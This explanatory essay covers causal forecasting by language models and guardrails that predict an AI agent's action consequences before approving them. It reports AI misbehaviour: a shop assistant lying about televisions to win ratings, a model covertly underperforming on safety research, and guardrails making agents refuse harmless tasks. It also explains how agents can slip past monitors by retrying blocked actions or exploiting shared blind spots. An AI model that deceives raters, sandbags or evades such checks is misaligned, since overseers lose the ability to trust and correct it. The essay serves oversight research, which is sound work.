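The game can also produce disasters on demand. In forecasts 180 to 210 turns ahead, the tested model gave each treasury only a 10% chance of ending up below a certain level, but about half did. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models gave worse probability distributions for quantities whose growth accelerates but may suddenly change regime, as in an epidemic or a financial bubble. Measuring average accuracy on ordinary questions would not have revealed this.

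### Puzzles about hidden causes

Other tests remove uncertainty about the world and examine only the reasoning. In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks under altered rules, such as addition in base 9, where 5 + 7 is 13. The models did worse than under the usual rules, which suggested that they relied partly on memorised procedures. But Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, point out that such tasks are not strictly counterfactual, because the problem states everything the solver needs and leaves no hidden circumstances to infer.

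Each question in CLadder, another benchmark from 2023, gives the probabilities in a short story and requires a yes-or-no answer about cause and effect. The rate-cut example could be one of these questions. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) generated new questions of this kind, and GPT-5.5 answered 81.4% of them correctly. Its accuracy ranged from 97.4% on the easiest type of question to 56.9% on the hardest, not far above guessing. Real forecasting is harder because the forecaster has to estimate the probabilities and work out which factors matter, such as crises.

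Vashishtha and colleagues test all three of Pearl's steps by hiding a number inside a short program:

```python
def f(x, r):  # r is a hidden whole number from 2 to 8
    if x > 15:
        return x + r if r < 5 else r * x
    return r - x
```

Suppose the program returned −6 when x was 10, and the solver is asked what it would have returned if x had been 20. The solver first has to work out that r was 4, and can then calculate the answer, 24. Without knowing r, the answer could be anything from 22 to 160. In some of the programs, several values of r fit the observation, and the solver has to list every answer they allow.

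For comparison, the researchers also asked each question with r revealed. When o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 knew r, they ran the programs well. When they had to infer it, they often failed to do so, and their accuracy was 25 to 40% lower. Small models trained on worked solutions improved on similar programs but not on unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, also improved performance on new kinds of program and on word problems.

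*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), which tested GPT-5 among other models, found weaknesses in the last step too. In symbolic problems, models often gave a stock answer instead of calculating what would follow from the change.

Open-ended questions are harder to grade. On the benchmark in *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 64.62 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.11, and models did better on scientific and technical scenarios. The scores measure whether an answer traces a coherent chain of causes and covers enough of the consequences. There is no record of what would have happened, so a well-argued answer could score highly and still be wrong.

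### Forecasts that agree with one another

Some forecasting errors can be detected without knowing the outcome. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, at least one of those probabilities is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures such conflicts by treating the forecasts as betting odds and calculating the profit that a gambler could guarantee.

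*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applies a similar measure to forecasts of share prices. In one case, a model gave a small fall a 40% chance and a small rise a 38.33% chance, which add up to 78.33%, but it gave "a small fall or a small rise" an 81.67% chance. A gambler who bets on each part and against the combination gains the difference, about 1.1% of the total stake, whatever the market does.

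Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the stake. Irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold. The models' accuracy differed far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. But the more consistent models were usually more accurate, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign of inaccuracy.

Consistency alone is a weak reason for trust. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. In the rate-cut example, the conditional forecasts pass the obvious check, since the risks with and without a cut average out to the overall risk of recession:

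0.26 × 37% + 0.74 × 11% ≈ 18%.

Such checks hardly constrain the causal forecast. In the 26% of cases where the bank would have cut rates anyway, forcing a cut changes nothing, and recessions in those cases add about 10 percentage points to the risk. In the other 74%, a forced cut might always cause a recession or never cause one, so any causal forecast between 10% and 84% is consistent with perfect forecasts of everything observable. That range includes both the true answer of 16.4% and the misleading 37%.

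### Scoring a choice that was never made

Like the wildfire commander, the bank can score only its forecast for the option it chose. Collecting many such scores doesn't solve the problem, because the bank chose each option in circumstances that seemed to call for it. The scores measure forecast accuracy when the bank follows its usual judgement, and in those cases the conditional forecaster has the advantage.

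Leaving some decisions to chance makes a fair test possible. For example, a foundation that cannot fund every promising application could draw lots among those it rates about equally. Before the draw, a model forecasts each project's success with and without a grant. We still see only one outcome per project, but because chance decides which one, we can test both sets of forecasts fairly, and the causal forecaster scores better on average. The result covers only applications in the draw and provides little evidence about projects the foundation would never consider funding.

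Even with results from a lottery, we can't check a forecast of what would have happened to one particular applicant if the draw had gone the other way, because we see only one of the two outcomes for each applicant. No trial could distinguish the two coin-toss models of a medical treatment for the same reason.

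## Can an overseer rely on a language model's prediction of what an action will do?

An overseer who has to approve or block an AI agent's next action needs the same kind of forecast as the central bank, but within seconds and thousands of times a day. Many of these forecasts are easier than predicting a recession, because the effects of a command or a click often appear at once. The hard cases are actions that look harmless but do damage later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python to get one project running. The project then works, but other programs that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. A judge that considers only the command could easily approve it, so several research groups have built guardrails that predict an action's consequences before judging it.

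### Guardrails that predict before they judge

SafePred, the system that Chen and colleagues built, works as follows.

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A language model describes how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task.
3. The same model compares this description with a list of safety rules and names any that the action would break.
4. If the risk is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and proposes something else.

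Chen and colleagues use a short summary for the long-range part of the forecast because they consider step-by-step rollouts too unreliable for this purpose. However, a study of web agents cited in Li and colleagues' survey of text simulators found that short descriptions of changes worked well over a few steps but degraded faster than other formats over longer horizons.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) uses the forecast to decide which tools an agent may have next. If an agent gains administrator access, the system can hide the tool that turns off the firewall, and the agent can still finish its work by configuring a single port. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) uses a small recurrent network to predict a numerical summary of the next state instead of a written forecast, and calculates risk scores from that summary. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds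 for SafePred in the same tests.

All of these guardrails have to predict the effect of an intervention, so they can make the same mistake as the forecaster who treated a rate cut as a sign of crisis. For example, administrators usually restore a server from a backup after something has gone wrong. A model trained on their records may associate restoring with data loss and block the action that would limit the damage.

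### How many harms they catch

The clearest test of forecasting is to compare a guardrail with a version that doesn't forecast. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to summarise where an agent's work is heading and then judge whether it is safe. The paper uses LPS-Bench, which tests whether computer agents recognise risks while planning long tasks. Without a guardrail, 84.2% of the unsafe outcomes occurred. A guardrail trained without forecasting reduced this to 21.1%, and the forecasting one reduced it to 7.5%. When the researchers supplied the true future instead of a forecast, the figure was 5.3%, so forecasting achieved about 86% of the improvement that perfect foresight would have brought over the guardrail trained without forecasting. On another benchmark, agents completed 68% of harmless tasks with the forecasting guardrail, the same as with no guardrail, but only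 52.6% with the version trained without forecasting.

In a similar comparison, Lin and colleagues tested DreamGuard without its prediction of the next state. It caught almost as many harmful runs (76.1%, down from 77.2%) but raised false alarms on 25.4% of safe runs, up from 9.8%.

They also compared DreamGuard with SafePred and with judges that don't simulate anything. The table includes two of these judges. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful runs caught, then the percentage of safe runs flagged by mistake.

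| Benchmark | DreamGuard | SafePred | AgentDoG-1.5 (no simulation) | PolicyGuard (no simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3 / 3.7 | 37.0 / 44.4 | 55.6 / 59.3 | 22.2 / 66.7 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 / 29.4 | 33.5 / 5.1 | 76.6 / 19.6 | 36.8 / 24.7 |
| ASB | 74.2 / 13.6 | 37.5 / 1.2 | 25.3 / 1.9 | 54.4 / 1.9 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2 / 9.8 | 14.7 / 30.8 | 37.0 / 0.9 | 85.1 / 32.5 |

DreamGuard's best result is on SafetyDrift, which also supplied its training data. Its false-alarm rate there was 3.7%, but that is probably a single false alarm because, judging from the published percentages, the test had only about 27 safe runs. On the three benchmarks it was not trained on, the rate ranged from 10% to 29%.

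SafePred did much worse in Lin and colleagues' test than in those run by its developers, Chen and colleagues, where it raised the share of tasks that complied with the safety rules from 54.8% to 97.6% on one benchmark and from 87% to 99% on another. Lin and colleagues' test may understate what SafePred can do, because they built a rival system and SafePred was designed for agents that operate a computer screen. But even in Chen and colleagues' tests, SafePred performed about as well on single actions as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a judge that checks text against written rules without simulating anything. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time with 4.5% false alarms, and the judge was right 89.4% of the time with 2.5% false alarms. SafePred must have caught more of the unsafe actions, since it was more accurate overall despite more false alarms, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many.

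Guardrails can also make an agent refuse harmless work. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) tested a guardrail for phone-operating agents that screens both the user's instructions and the agent's actions. The published scores imply that, with the guardrail, GPT-5.1 carried out 13% of high-risk tasks, down from 37%, but refused 22% of low-risk tasks, up from 1%.

### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

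Benchmarks contain far more harm than ordinary work does, which makes false alarms look less important than they are. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, and that a screen catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 2% of harmless ones. Then

harmful actions flagged = 0.9 × 10 = 9,

harmless actions flagged = 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200.

Nine of the 209 flagged actions are harmful. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each will take about seven hours to check them all. By then, a tenth harmful action, which was not flagged, will already have run.

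At the same rate of harm, SafePred's 4.5% false-alarm rate would produce 450 false alarms, compared with 250 for the judge without simulation. SafePred could catch at most ten more harmful actions in exchange for those 200 extra false alarms. That may be worthwhile if a harmful action could destroy a company's database, but not if the worst outcome is a misplaced file.

Running a second check on the 209 flagged actions, with the same error rates, would leave a person about eight harmful actions and four false alarms to review if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. If it made exactly the same mistakes, all 209 would remain.

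### Whether the agent makes use of the forecast

Zhao and colleagues tested four models, using each as both the agent and the predictor. The agents worked with no predictions, with predictions on request, or under a forced check that could block their actions. The table compares the forced check with no predictions. Safety and completion are scores out of 100, and the last column gives the percentage of simulated household tasks that the agent completed safely.

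| Model | Digital work: safety | Digital work: completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0% |

The forced check made digital work safer for every model but used about six times as many tokens. In household tasks, it helped only one model. Optional forecasts helped little. Agents requested a forecast in 25 to 47% of digital runs and usually changed their action afterwards, but they rarely replaced an unsafe action with a safe one.

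To find out why the forced check worked, the researchers tampered with its output. When they replaced the explanation with unrelated text but still blocked actions according to the original verdict, Qwen's safety score rose by another 3.5 points while completion fell by 10.5. The explanation therefore seems to help the agent finish its task more than it helps safety. When they reversed the verdicts as well, safety reached 90.1 but completion dropped to 13.7. Most actions are harmless, so the reversed check probably blocked most of the work. Because an agent that does very little breaks few rules, a high safety score is weak evidence that a guardrail's predictions are right.

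The researchers also replaced the forecast with the real result of running each action in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the environment. Safety was 84.7, about the same as with the model's own forecasts. Better predictions of single actions would probably not have prevented the remaining violations, because an action can pass every available check and still make a later harmful action possible.

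### Showing people simulated outcomes

A simulation can also help people judge an AI system's answers during training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so training rewards the model for making them expect good results.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using small language models as shop assistants and a larger one as the customer. In one example, the customer wanted an 8K television, and the assistant falsely said that two of the available televisions were 8K. During training, customers became more satisfied while their real benefit fell below zero, the score for buying nothing.

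The remedy was to simulate the purchase and show the rater what the customer got before asking for a rating. With this change, the real benefit rose during training and ended above zero. The method doesn't require a perfect simulator. If the simulator's input excludes the assistant's sales talk, its errors can't depend on that talk, so the assistant can't exploit them by making false promises.

This removes the reward for misleading the rater, but the assistant can still gain from errors that the simulator makes consistently. If the simulator overrates one brand of television, an assistant that steers customers to that brand will earn higher ratings. The simulator's task was also easy here, because a product table determined whether a purchase met the customer's needs. The consequences of medical or legal advice would be much harder to simulate.

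### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The predictor itself may be untrustworthy. Language models learn from text by people who flatter, lie and pursue their own aims, and later training often rewards the models for pleasing people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called *Scientist AI*, meant to avoid this. Its training data distinguish "somebody claimed x" from "x is true", and the predictor learns to estimate how probable x is given all the evidence. Training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers.

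*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) had already proposed Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an action when the probability of harm passes a threshold. The newer version compares acting with abstaining. It withholds approval if

log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α,

where p₁ is the probability of harm if the system acts, p₀ is the probability if it abstains, and α is a limit that people set. If acting raises the risk from 0.1 to 1%, the difference is 2.3 and a limit of 1 would stop the action. In an emergency where the risk is 50% either way, the difference is zero and the action may go ahead.

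Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous with this guardrail in place. Serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk. They argue that such patterns are rare among possible predictors and that training does not favour them.

The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. An honest predictor trained on the thermostat's log still couldn't determine what the heater does. Ideally, it would assign some probability to each rule that fits the log. The design also depends on a process for separating claims from facts. Bengio and colleagues state requirements for this process but give no algorithm.

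### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework for proving that an AI system is safe. It combines a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the world model.

Whether the proof holds in reality depends on the world model. If the model misplaces at most a share ε of the probability at each step, then over H steps

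true chance of harm ≤ chance of harm in the model + Hε.

The best simulator of a household text game predicted 99.9% of replies correctly, or roughly ε = 0.001. Over 100 steps, proving that the risk is one in a million under the model would then guarantee only that the true risk is below about 10%. To keep the added risk to one in a million, ε would have to be one in 100 million, and that limit would have to hold for every state and action, not just on average. Engineers might achieve this for a machine with a few well-understood parts, but it would be much harder for an agent with internet access.

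### Asking what one would observe

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) suggests getting useful work from a predictor by describing an observation and asking what else one would observe. For example, a user could supply the title page of a future paper on AI safety and have the model predict the rest.

The model then has to infer what kind of world would contain such a page. If it expects AI systems to write most papers by that date, it will predict what an AI system would write, and that system might have bad intentions. Conditioning also produced the misleading 37% in the rate-cut example, so it can't by itself show what an action would cause. If a premise is very unlikely, probabilities conditioned on it may be meaningless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore recommends that a guardrail reject such premises, especially where harm could result.

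### The overseen model as the system to predict

One can also try to predict the behaviour of the AI system itself. Transluce's 2026 plan, *Foundation Models for Oversight*, does this by turning an overseer's questions into short programs. The actions are prompts, further training and changes to the model's internal activity, and the observations are the model's outputs and internal activity.

Suppose an overseer wants to know which types of task a model performs worse on because it believes it is being tested. A program generates tasks of one type and runs the model on them with and without a label that mentions a safety evaluation. It has another model rate the replies, prints whether the label lowered the average rating by more than 1.5 points, and then prints the type of task. An assistant trained to predict each line of output from the preceding lines learns to name the types of task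 that go with a drop.

This is Bayesian inference:

P(task type | drop) ∝ P(drop | task type) × P(task type).

Suppose 1% of the generated tasks are debugging tasks, and a drop occurs in 60% of those and 1% of all others. A task with a drop then has a 38% chance of being a debugging task. If debugging made up 10% of the tasks, the chance would be 87%. The answers depend on which inputs the developers generate, and Transluce warns that an unnatural mix could lead to poor inferences.

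Developers can intervene on a model as often as they like, so they can collect the varied data that recordings of ordinary use lack. To do this, Transluce proposes about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each. An overseer can also check an answer by running the program, but this confirms only what the program measures, and the model that rates the replies may judge them poorly. Knowing how an agent behaves in such experiments also doesn't show what its actions will do to a company's servers.

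### When the data contain little harm

Competent people and agents rarely cause serious damage, so recordings of their actions contain few examples of it. Yu and colleagues measured the effect on 204 recorded phone sessions, half of them harmful. Training a model on ordinary phone use slightly improved its predictions of the next screen, from 70.2 to 71.4% correct, but the share of harmful sessions it recognised fell from 64 to 51%.

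One way to get the missing examples is to generate them. Yu and colleagues had a language model write ten safe and ten unsafe interactions for each of 100 popular apps, and added other safety data. A model trained on this data recognised 79% of the harmful sessions, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the harmless ones. The model judged complete sessions, which is easier than judging each action before it runs.

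Adding examples of harm also distorts the probabilities. SeerGuard's training data contained one unsafe example for every two safe ones. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful in use, the model's odds have to be multiplied by

(1/999) / (1/2) ≈ 0.002.

After correction, a predicted 90% chance of harm (odds of 9 to 1) becomes about 1.8%. The correction assumes that the invented harmful actions resemble real ones, which is hard to check when real ones are scarce.

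Developers can also have the model predict effects and use written rules to decide which are unacceptable. A model can learn what deletion does from thousands of harmless deletions. Zhao and colleagues found that giving predictors the full rules for a task could improve their recall, though several models missed more of the risks that arose in later steps. This approach still fails for effects that never occur in ordinary use, such as the permanent loss of a folder that an agent always backs up first. For those, developers can run the harmful action in a sandbox and record what happens.

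### When the agent adapts to the screen

A screen's recall matters most on the actions the agent proposes, and these change as the agent learns. Suppose an agent sometimes uses 100 different harmful shortcuts and the screen blocks 90 of them. If training rewards finished tasks, the blocked shortcuts get no reward and the agent stops using them, while the other ten are still rewarded. The screen used to catch 90% of the shortcuts, but it catches none of those that remain. A planner exploits its model's errors by the same process, which doesn't require any intention to deceive.

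The Scientist AI proof offers only partial protection. An agent that tries many actions can find isolated underestimates of risk, even if coordinated ones are unlikely.

Developers can keep the guardrail out of the agent's training so that the agent earns no reward from the guardrail's mistakes. They can also run a random sample of approved actions in a sandbox to estimate how much harm the guardrail misses among the agent's current proposals. They should also limit how many times the agent can revise a blocked action. If every revision were still harmful and had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of five would pass 41% of the time. Handing the decision to a person after one or two blocks would reduce this risk.

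### When the predictor and the agent are wrong together

Asking a model to predict an action's harm may add little if the model proposed the action because it didn't foresee that harm. Suppose an agent overlooks the danger in 100 of 1,000 risky situations and acts. A predictor that independently misses a tenth of all dangers will let ten of those actions through, but one that misses the same dangers as the agent will let through all 100. Both predictors would have a recall of 90% in a test on all 1,000 situations.

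An overseer could use a different model as the predictor, but the evidence that this helps is weak so far. Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and varied the predictor. Forced checks raised the agent's safety score by 8.3 points with its own predictions, 3.7 with those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 2.7 with those of Gemini-3.7-Flash. The agent's score without forecasts varied by two points between these comparisons, so the differences may be partly chance. The scores also don't show which harms each pair of models missed. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may miss the same harms. A sandbox or a simulator written as code would be more independent, where one is available.

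A predictor may also perform worse on safety work than on other work. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. Predicting an action's effects is a different task, so an overseer needs to test the predictor in that role. The overseer can request the same prediction once as part of a safety review and once as part of ordinary planning, then compare both with the action's actual effects. Harmless actions are enough to reveal a general drop in accuracy. Testing whether the predictor overlooks harm in particular also requires harmful actions whose effects have already been recorded in a sandbox.

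## How can an overseer tell when a rollout should not be trusted?

Testing a predictor before deployment shows how often it is wrong, but during use an overseer also has to decide which predictions to distrust. Several warning signals can help, but each misses some kinds of error.

| Signal | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | Unfamiliar states and actions | Familiar-looking cases where something unrecorded has changed |
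| Disagreement among separately trained models | Questions on which training led the models to different answers | Errors that all the models share |
| Calibrated prediction sets | The usual size of errors in cases like the calibration cases | Larger errors in other kinds of case |
| Violated conservation laws | Impossible outcomes | Possible outcomes that are wrong |
| A language model's stated confidence | Which tasks are more likely to fail | How likely they are to fail |
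| Errors observed so far | A change in the system since training | Harm that comes before the first observation |

### Where training data are scarce

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that bad rollouts are mainly caused by poor coverage in the training data. They define a hallucination as a rollout that looks plausible but departs from what the real system would do. They trained a 350-million-parameter video model on 200 simulated tasks, from robot arms to arcade games, and tested three warning signals that don't require labelled errors.

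- *Re-encoding residual*: turn the predicted state into a picture, turn the picture back into a state, and measure the difference.
- *Instability*: the model refines each prediction in several steps, so measure how much the prediction is still changing in the later ones.
- *Variance across seeds*: generate the same prediction from different random noise and measure the spread.

All three signals rise when a scene contains a lot of movement, so the researchers divided them by the amount of movement. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each adjusted signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the rollout error, where 1 would mean the signal ranked the sequences in exactly the order of their error.

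They also measured how well the signals pick out the tasks on which the model fails, using AUROC, the probability that a failing task gets a higher score than a sound one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For tasks on which the model largely ignored the actions, the signals reached 0.87 to 0.89, and distance from the nearest training examples reached 0.81. For tasks on which rollouts diverged from reality, the signals reached 0.92 to 0.94, and distance reached 0.73. However, the amount of movement in the scene alone reached 0.93 on divergence. A rollout counted as divergent if it was no better than repeating the last frame, which is hard to beat when little moves, so this definition may explain part of the signals' success.

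To test the remedy, Hansen and Wang gave the model ten new tasks. At first, its rollouts typically had about 18 times the squared error of repeating the last frame. They then collected 50 trajectories per task, choosing actions with a high re-encoding residual, and trained the model further. The error fell to about half that of repeating the last frame. But 50 trajectories of random actions reduced the error almost as much, and 50 of human play reduced it more, so most of the improvement came from simply having varied data on the new tasks. Targeting high-residual actions seemed to matter more for planning, where the average score was 0.33 with targeted data and 0.23 with random data, though each task had only three test episodes.

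The correlation of 0.8 comes from sequences in the same 200 tasks as the training data, where an overseer needs warnings least. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested disagreement among five models on sequences further from the training data. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027, no better than chance, when the actions were random. On two other families of models, disagreement ranked errors better than distance from the training data did, and combining the two signals was slightly worse than using disagreement alone.

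Distance also depends on what one measures. In the thermostat's log, the temperature 20 °C and the heater setting "off" are both familiar, but they never occur together. Measuring distance separately for temperature and setting would give no warning about holding the heater off at 20 °C.

### Models that agree and are wrong

Disagreement between models is a useful signal only if they fill the gaps in their data differently, and they often fill them in the same way. In the log where a controller sets u = −0.7x and the true rule is x′ = 1.2x + u, any rule x′ = ax + bu with a − 0.7b = 0.5 fits perfectly. Suppose we train ten such models by gradient descent, starting from small random values of a and b. Because u is always −0.7x in this log, each training step moves (a, b) only along the direction (1, −0.7), so all ten models end up near a = 0.34 and b = −0.23. If the controller is switched off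 at x = 1, they all predict that the next x will be about 0.34, but it will be 1.2.

The little disagreement that remains comes from the random starting values. If those have a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.06, and the truth is 15 standard deviations away. With starting values ten times as large, the truth is only 1.5 standard deviations away. The log is the same in both cases, and the same question can't be answered from it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a similar result for ensembles trained once on a fixed dataset. Their disagreement can be noise left over from the starting values, and the size of that noise depends on a training setting.

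Larger networks can also agree with each other when they are wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained graph networks converge to very similar predictions and still agree on unfamiliar data, where their errors grow.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained an ensemble to model a simulated car from 1,500 recordings, then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. None of the recordings showed slipping, so no member of the ensemble had learned to predict it. Their disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the warning threshold until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's own method measures the error between each prediction and the next observation. This error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the safety system steered away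 in time. The method needs time between the first large error and the harm, so it can't help with a single irreversible action.

In a long rollout, disagreement within the ensemble can fall while the error grows. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in a common type of model that predicts a compressed summary of camera images. Rollouts that began in unusual states drifted back towards familiar ones, on which the ensemble agrees, although the real system had gone elsewhere. The familiar states often had high rewards, so the model could also overestimate rewards.

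Disagreement among an ensemble's predictors can rank errors well but badly understate their size. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published ensemble of five predictors that models a four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. But only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation of the ensemble's spread, compared with 68% for a calibrated model. One reason is that the software feeds the average of the five predictions back to every predictor, which stops differences from building up. When each predictor continued from its own output, the figure rose to 33%. An overseer could use this ensemble to decide which rollouts to review first, but not to estimate the chance of a large error.

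Language models share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

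If n forecasters have errors of equal size and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. By this formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the correlation may come from surprises that nobody could have foreseen, which affect every forecaster, so the figure probably overstates how alike the models' reasoning is.

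### Impossible outcomes and stated confidence

An overseer can check a rollout against a conservation law without relying on a second model. If a ball in the rollout gains energy with no outside source, the rollout is wrong. Software has similar rules. A transfer between two accounts should not change their total, and a file should not disappear unless something deletes it.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes impossible predicted states, which no action could produce, from possible states that don't follow from the action taken. Conservation laws mostly catch the impossible states. The paper also presents a detector trained on real transitions to recognise predictions that are unreachable from the current state, which reached an AUROC of up to 0.80 in two navigation environments. The main version of the detector ignores the action. If a simulator wrongly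 predicted that deleting a folder would leave every file in place, neither conservation laws nor this version of the detector would flag the error, because the predicted state is possible.

An overseer can also ask a language model how sure it is. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at 22% of their tasks. Asking before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than asking afterwards, and asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated answers. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it. The paper concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking but isn't a probability until the overseer corrects it against past results.

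### Prediction sets with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* makes this kind of correction with a guarantee. As *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) explains, it works with any fixed model. Collect n calibration cases that played no part in training, measure the model's error in each, and sort the errors. If α is the share of misses one can accept, find the error in position

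k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

counting from the smallest. The prediction set contains every outcome within that distance of the prediction.

Suppose we have 99 calibration cases for the heated room and accept misses in 10% of cases. Then k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 °C, a prediction of 19 °C becomes a range from 18.6 to 19.4 °C. If a new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100. Errors ranked 1 to 90 fall inside the range, so the range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true temperature.

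The argument holds only if the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one. If the thermostat was in control in all 99 cases, a new case with the heater held off is not exchangeable with them. The rival model that ignores the heater would get the same narrow range as the true rule, but its prediction would be wrong by 2 °C with the heater held off, five times the error the range allows.

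*C-GRPO* (2026) analyses how coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction sets, drops as new cases become less like the calibration cases. Let d be the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions of the calibration cases and the new cases give to the same event. If coverage is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α when the distributions match, it is at least 1 − α − d when they differ. If d is 0.2, a 90% guarantee becomes 70%. For an action that never occurs in the calibration cases, d is 1 and nothing is guaranteed. *When Environments Shift* (2026) widens the prediction regions to allow for such differences, but this requires an upper limit on the difference.

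The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so, like high overall accuracy, it can hold even when the model is wrong about every deletion. Calibrating separately on deletions would expose these errors, provided there are enough deletions to calibrate on.

Cao and Bansal use an adaptive version that widens the range after each miss and narrows it after each hit. After T steps, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

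(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ),

where λ is the size of each adjustment, and this holds whatever the data are like. With their settings, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the gap is at most 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. That is useful for a robot making thousands of small movements, but it allows any particular prediction to be badly wrong.

Calibration can't restore information that the model has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe and an unsafe situation have the same internal representation, a filter has to treat them alike. If the simulator doesn't keep track of backups, the filter can either block every deletion or allow some harmful ones, whatever threshold the overseer chooses.

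### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a model makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the trials leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The limit of about 1% for 300 clean robot trials came from this. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

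The trials have to be independent, and a dataset often has fewer independent trials than its size suggests. Singh's dataset has 10,000 rows but only 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps. Even with no errors in 20 trials, an error rate as high as 14% is still plausible.

The limit also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the trials. Suppose one action in 1,000 deletes a folder that has no backup, and the model is wrong about all of these deletions and right about everything else. A random sample of 300 actions has a 74% chance of including none of them. The 1% limit would be correct, since the true error rate is 0.1%. But if the agent moves to a job in which a fifth of its actions are such deletions, the error rate rises to 20%.

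### A test built around interventions

An overseer should therefore choose trials by which actions matter, not by how often they occur. Training data can be chosen the same way. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, simulated two colliding discs and trained the same type of model on three kinds of data. They then changed both the horizontal and vertical velocity of one disc and measured the error after a 12-step rollout. The error was 0.179 for models trained only on unedited trajectories, 0.130 for models also trained on edits to one velocity component, and 0.050 for models trained on edits to both. Even the first group passed the study's success test in 88% of cases, so broader training mainly made answers more precise.

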